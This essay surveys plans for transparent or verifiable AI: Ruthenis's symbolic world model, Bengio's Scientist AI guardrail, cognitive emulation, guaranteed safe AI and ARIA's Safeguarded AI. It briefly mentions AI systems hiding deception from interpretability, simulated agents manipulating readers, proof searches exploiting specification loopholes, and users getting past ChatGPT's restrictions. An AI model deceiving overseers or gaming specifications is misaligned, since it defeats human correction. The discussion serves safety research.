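Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the makers of an AI that acts in many fields would have to verify what it is trying to do, because they could not foresee its actions. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves either, but they had good reason to expect those moves to lead towards a win. In principle, then, only a general AI's goals need to be readable, and its knowledge could be vast and opaque.

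Current language models do not allow this, because training mixes knowledge and decision-making in the same weights. Even with a separate list of goals, a goal such as "do not harm people" would depend on what the system's world model classifies as harm and as people. The driving network that labels pedestrians as red lights could have a good rule about pedestrians and still fail to apply it to them.

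In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, summarised a common view that logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones. This would be a reason to invest in them for safety-critical uses even if they perform worse. But Muehlhauser also asked whether the advantage lasts as systems grow. A system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilities) with 200 nodes, but the same may not be true with 100,000 of each. A user can at least get the probability of a statement from the Bayesian network, which is not always possible with rules.

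### Ruthenis's plan for a readable model of the world

In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) proposes building a symbolic world model that contains enough knowledge to deal with the dangers of AI. Researchers might, for example, learn from it how to interpret neural networks fully or how to increase human intelligence. The model would have no goals and take no actions. Ruthenis compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. Researchers wouldn't have to read all of it, but they would have to be able to find and understand any part they needed.

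Software would compress a large and varied collection of data by looking for its shortest description in a language people can read, such as Python. Ruthenis accepts that earlier symbolic learners failed and blames the difficulty of searching through symbolic structures. He therefore requires only the output to be symbolic and leaves open how the software finds it.

Ruthenis's first argument comes from how people think. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand economies and living bodies by chunking, which means grouping parts into a whole and then reasoning about the whole. A biologist can think about an organ without thinking about each of its cells. Ruthenis concludes that people can understand the world in steps, each simple once they know the earlier ones.

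He also argues that this works because of how the world is organised, not just how people think. According to the *natural abstraction* hypothesis, the parts of a system are roughly independent once its high-level state is known. In a container of gas, for instance, the temperature and pressure capture nearly everything you could learn about the molecules at one end from those at the other. If the hypothesis is right, any good learner should discover temperature.

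Compression would favour such abstractions because they save space. For two variables,

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X; Y),

where H is the average number of bits needed to describe something and I is the information the two variables share. Suppose each of 1,000 measurements takes 10 bits, and six of those bits are the same in every measurement. Describing each one separately takes 10,000 bits. Stating the shared part once and then the remaining four bits of each takes only 4,006. The shared part is the abstraction.

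### Would the shortest description contain abstractions?

Ruthenis defends this picture of the world in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* (2025). A reader pointed out that if the laws of physics are simple, the shortest description of history may consist of those laws and the starting state of the universe. Everything else follows from these, so mentioning cells, people or economies would not shorten it.

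Ruthenis conceded that his first answer failed and offered another. A computer can store the starting state only to a limited precision, and later events depend on ever more distant decimal places, as with the rule 4x(1 − x) from the first section. A description of a long history would therefore need a great many digits, and describing the structures that appear later might take less space. The reader was not convinced, and also suggested limiting the memory the description may use when it runs. This could favour abstractions, since they save work as well as space.

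In practice, no software could calculate today's economy from the beginning of the universe, so a real compressor would have to use shortcuts. The objection still shows that a description can be short without being readable. Ruthenis treats these theoretical arguments as secondary and relies mainly on the fact that science has repeatedly found simple laws at higher levels.

### What if the model invents its own language?

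The best description of the world may need concepts that people do not have. The compressor could then define a new language and write the model in it, and the result might be as hard to read as a neural network.

Ruthenis answers that the compressor would have to define the new language in Python, and every part of the definition would add to the total length. The shortest definition should therefore be a chain of simple steps, each using terms from earlier ones. A neural network would make for a long definition, because every weight would have to be listed. A reader could trace any unfamiliar term back to ordinary Python, then learn the new terms one by one.

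This argument has a gap, because a description does not have to list a network's weights if it includes a program that learns them. A compressed file could contain a short training program like Karpathy's, which would learn the weights from the data already unpacked and add nothing further to the file's length. A symbolic description might still be shorter, but counting the weights does not prove it.

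The chain of definitions could also be long. If each term uses three others and the chain is ten levels deep, a single term can depend on up to 88,572 definitions. Reading them at one a minute would take almost 1,500 hours, though far less if many terms share the same definitions. Ruthenis expects some of the code to sacrifice clarity for brevity and hopes to correct this with practical adjustments. Shapiro's unstructured chess trees and Stitch's numbered functions suggest that making the code clear could take a lot of work.

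Ruthenis also argues that requiring a readable language adds only a fixed overhead. This is true of the description's length, but finding the description may become much harder. In a search that tries programs in order of length, each additional bit doubles the number of candidates, so a fixed overhead of 100 bits multiplies the work by about 10^30. He does not propose such a simple search, but he has not published a method that avoids the problem.

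### Objections to the plan

One critic of the agenda argues that people cannot read their own world models. Speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state, and scientists often cannot explain how they recognise a promising idea. Science may look readable only because researchers have to explain their results to each other. Ruthenis responds that people can still retrieve and use a huge number of concepts, and that an external model this clear would be very useful. The critic agrees that it would be useful but doubts that it could compete with opaque AI, and guesses, with great uncertainty, that a readable version of a future "GPT-10" would be about as useful as an opaque GPT-6.

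Another objection uses Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis answers that complex things can still be well organised. Wikipedia contains far more than anyone can remember, but people can look up what they need. This is a good answer to the theorem, which concerns only total size, but it does not show that a learner would organise its knowledge like an encyclopedia.

The most serious objection is practical. Another researcher wrote that the plan seems to need a revolution in program induction, the learning of programs from data. Researchers in that field already use neural networks to guide their searches and have studied hierarchical concepts for decades. Work on natural abstractions has not clearly produced a practical algorithm. The researcher called the goal "a distant point on a nearly blank map". Ruthenis replied that a problem can become easier when people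 approach it from a different field, just as engineers achieved high speeds by building cars rather than breeding faster horses. He chose to give his specific reasons for optimism in private.

*Research Agenda* divides the technical problem into three parts:

- **Learning an abstraction from many examples of it.** Ruthenis considers the theory well developed. The software would have to separate information that several variables share from information that appears only when they are combined. In parity, for instance, neither of two bits alone reveals whether their sum is odd, but both together do.
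- **Recognising a known abstraction in new data.** The front page of a newspaper describes different events each day, so the software cannot permanently link a position on the page to one thing in the world. Ruthenis has an idea of how to solve this but no formal theory.
- **Sorting raw data into examples of the same thing.** Here he has only preliminary ideas.

The software needs sorted examples to learn an abstraction, but it must already have some abstractions to sort the examples.

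A world model may also have to include people and AI systems, since they shape so much of what happens. Some critics worry that an accurate enough simulation of an intelligent agent could try to manipulate whoever reads the results. Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the data, for example by modelling only biology. This would also make the model smaller and easier to read, but the model would contain less of the knowledge the plan needs. Steven Byrnes objected that there are endless facts to learn about anything, even wrinkled shirts, and he thinks only a system that wants something can decide which ones are worth learning. Ruthenis replied that people could decide by choosing the data and the questions.

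### Where the agenda stands

Ruthenis posted the last part of the series in September 2025 and had published no further essay on the forum by late March 2026. The lack of new essays is weak evidence about progress, because he believes powerful compression algorithms could help people build dangerous AI and should stay private. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the method works.

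According to Manifund's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, the grantmaker Thomas Larsen gave the plan $40,000 because so few people were thinking seriously about the whole problem, though he expected that it would probably not matter. Around September 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $50,000. Ruthenis had estimated that the project would take three to five years, and listed others building general AI first as one of its main risks.

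Related research looks for natural abstractions inside neural networks. *The Plan − 2025 Update* proposes training networks with different designs on different data and checking whether they represent the same things in the same way. If so, researchers might learn which concepts a readable model should contain, but they would still have to write or extract the model.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also wants an AI that explains the world without acting in it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues call this design Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both give estimates of their uncertainty. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

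Scientists would read the theories behind particular answers but would not have to read the whole system, which could include large neural networks. The plan therefore relies less on transparency than Ruthenis's does, and more on training a system that has no goals and gives honest probabilities. Bengio and colleagues doubt that inspection alone can make AI agents safe. Interpretability methods may detect deception, but they cannot prove that there is none. Developers who remove only the deception they can detect may produce systems that hide it better.

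Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm. Operators would block actions whose estimated probability is above some limit. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 and AI agents take a million actions a day, each just below it. Even if every estimate is accurate, about 100 actions a day could cause harm. The people who set the limit would need to understand this and know what the system counts as harm.

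### Restricting how people build AI

In 2023 the AI company Conjecture proposed *cognitive emulation*. This approach aims for systems that solve problems in steps similar to a person's, so that engineers know in advance what each system can and cannot do. Engineers would have to understand the system's design and the limits of each component, but they would not have to read every fact in it.

The argument for this kind of plan comes from computer security. Engineers usually secure a complex system by restricting how they build it, because securing an arbitrary program afterwards is much harder. For example, developers can avoid putting a backdoor in their own program, but may be unable to rule one out in someone else's. On this view, safe AI needs methods that never produce anything like the Collatz problem.

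Restricting programs works for properties that the restriction itself guarantees, such as that a program will stop. Readability is harder to guarantee. Circuits of logic gates always stop too, but nobody can follow a large one. If a language model carries out the steps of a cognitive emulation, restricting the program around it does not make the model itself readable.

Restrictions can also greatly increase the computation needed for training. Training transformers with very few connections takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, although researchers have not yet tried hard to make it efficient. Bengio and colleagues describe intense competition between companies and between countries. A developer that gives up a lot of performance to make its models readable may fall behind unless others accept the same restriction.

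One compromise is to make only some skills readable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes research on extracting part of what a network has learned as formally verified code, as Michaud and colleagues did for small networks. It compares this to a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that reproduces how they recognise their mother's face. The method therefore suits control and calculation better than perception, and the verified program may still depend on an opaque network to identify what is around it.

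### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of plans in which the AI itself can stay opaque. These plans need three other components. For a self-driving car, a very simple version might be:

| Component | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | States what must not happen | The car never hits a stationary obstacle. |
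| World model | Describes how actions affect the world | Braking slows the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. |
| Verifier | Checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | Software confirms that the car always leaves enough room to stop. |

At 20 metres per second, this car needs at most 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop once it starts braking. A reader can check this without knowing anything about the network that drives the car. The world model can be short because it gives only a cautious minimum for the braking force and does not simulate the tyres.

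But the proof is only as good as this assumption. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would need 200 metres. In general,

probability of harm ≤ probability that the world model is wrong + probability of harm if it is right.

If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million but the world model it relies on has a one in 100 chance of being wrong, the total risk could still be about one in 100. Improving the proof would hardly reduce that risk, so people would do better to examine the model.

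Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI had experts test ChatGPT for months, but users got around its restrictions within a day. A car that averages one accident per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, so passing that test doesn't establish that a car is any safer. Other drivers may also change their behaviour once they get used to self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent for their approach. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade.

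A bridge can fail in only a limited number of ways, though, whereas the world model for a general AI would have to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. If the specification forbids harm to people, the model may need to include medicine, markets and politics. People would then have to judge whether this enormous model is correct, which is close to the problem Ruthenis is trying to solve. Even PoE-World's long model of a single video game predicted most frames wrongly. Cautious assumptions can shorten a model, but if they allow too many possible outcomes, the verifier won't be able to prove that anything useful is safe.

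### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million British programme, the largest test of these ideas that has published its progress in detail. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a public body that funds ambitious research. The programme, initially led by Dalrymple, aimed to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing a power grid, with mathematical guarantees of safety. The hope was that this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

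Rapid progress in AI led ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme to change its plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme no longer needed to train its own specialised AI, because general models would probably soon have the necessary skills. The programme moved £18 million from that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application.

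Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan from May 2026, she writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which will run until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, for example by protecting critical software from attack. This goal is more achievable but narrower, because verified software can protect a water system from a dangerous AI without making that AI any safer.

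Some evidence suggests that the narrower goal is realistic. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. However, proofs have historically required much more work as systems grow. A 1995 review that Muehlhauser quotes found that even in a well-known success, engineers had applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the system. Ammann expects large numbers of AI agents to reduce this work.

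The plans therefore depend on human readers to very different degrees:

| Plan | What people have to understand | Who would read it | How much there is to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis's world model | Any part they use, and the definitions behind it | Researchers | As much as in a vast codebase |
| Scientist AI | The theories behind an answer, and what counts as harm | Scientists and operators | One answer at a time |
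| Cognitive emulation | The design and the limits of each component | Engineers | The whole design, but not every fact |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The specification and the world model | Developers and regulators | Little for one controller, possibly a huge amount for a general AI |
| ARIA's current programme | Specifications and assumptions for critical software | Engineers and auditors | Depends on the component |

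### Checking a proof before understanding it

Some of the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 were in a form that software could check, so people could know that a result was correct before they understood why. A proof checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. It can do this without any information about how anyone found the proof or what the main idea is.

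The same approach can work for an AI that controls a machine. Suppose a heating system halves the difference x between the actual and the desired temperature every minute. Then x² falls to a quarter of its value every minute, which proves that the temperature approaches the target. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. For a complicated system, a neural network can learn one. Ammann points out that checking the function can be far easier than finding it. People don't need to be able to read the network as long as software can confirm that its output always falls.

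People do have to read the statement the software has proved. For example, someone who heard only that a computer had accepted Lech Mazur's proof about the Collatz problem could easily think the proof covered every starting number and not just a fraction of them.

A specification can also leave out something its writers took for granted. If a sorting program only has to return a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A lender could prove that no one with three late payments gets a loan, but the proof would also hold for a program that refuses everybody. An AI that searches for any program with a valid proof may well find such loopholes.

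Ammann writes that as software takes over more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people have to examine these carefully. The programme is developing tools that show reviewers unusual cases, hidden assumptions and examples that break a rule. It also plans to monitor systems in use. For instance, a monitor in the self-driving car could detect that the brakes were weaker than in the world model and switch to a more cautious controller.

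Reviewers also have to trust the proof checker, as the bug behind the false Collatz "disproof" showed. A checker can be small and work for many different proofs, so it is worth examining thoroughly. Anyone who relies on a proof also needs to know that it describes the system in use, not an earlier version.

Some parts of a specification are value judgments, such as how much risk of a blackout is acceptable or which harms matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave these decisions to public deliberation. The people affected would then need to understand the specification well enough to object to it, even if they could never follow the proof. This could be difficult, because a specification for a national power grid would be far longer than any of the rule sets in the experiments on readers.
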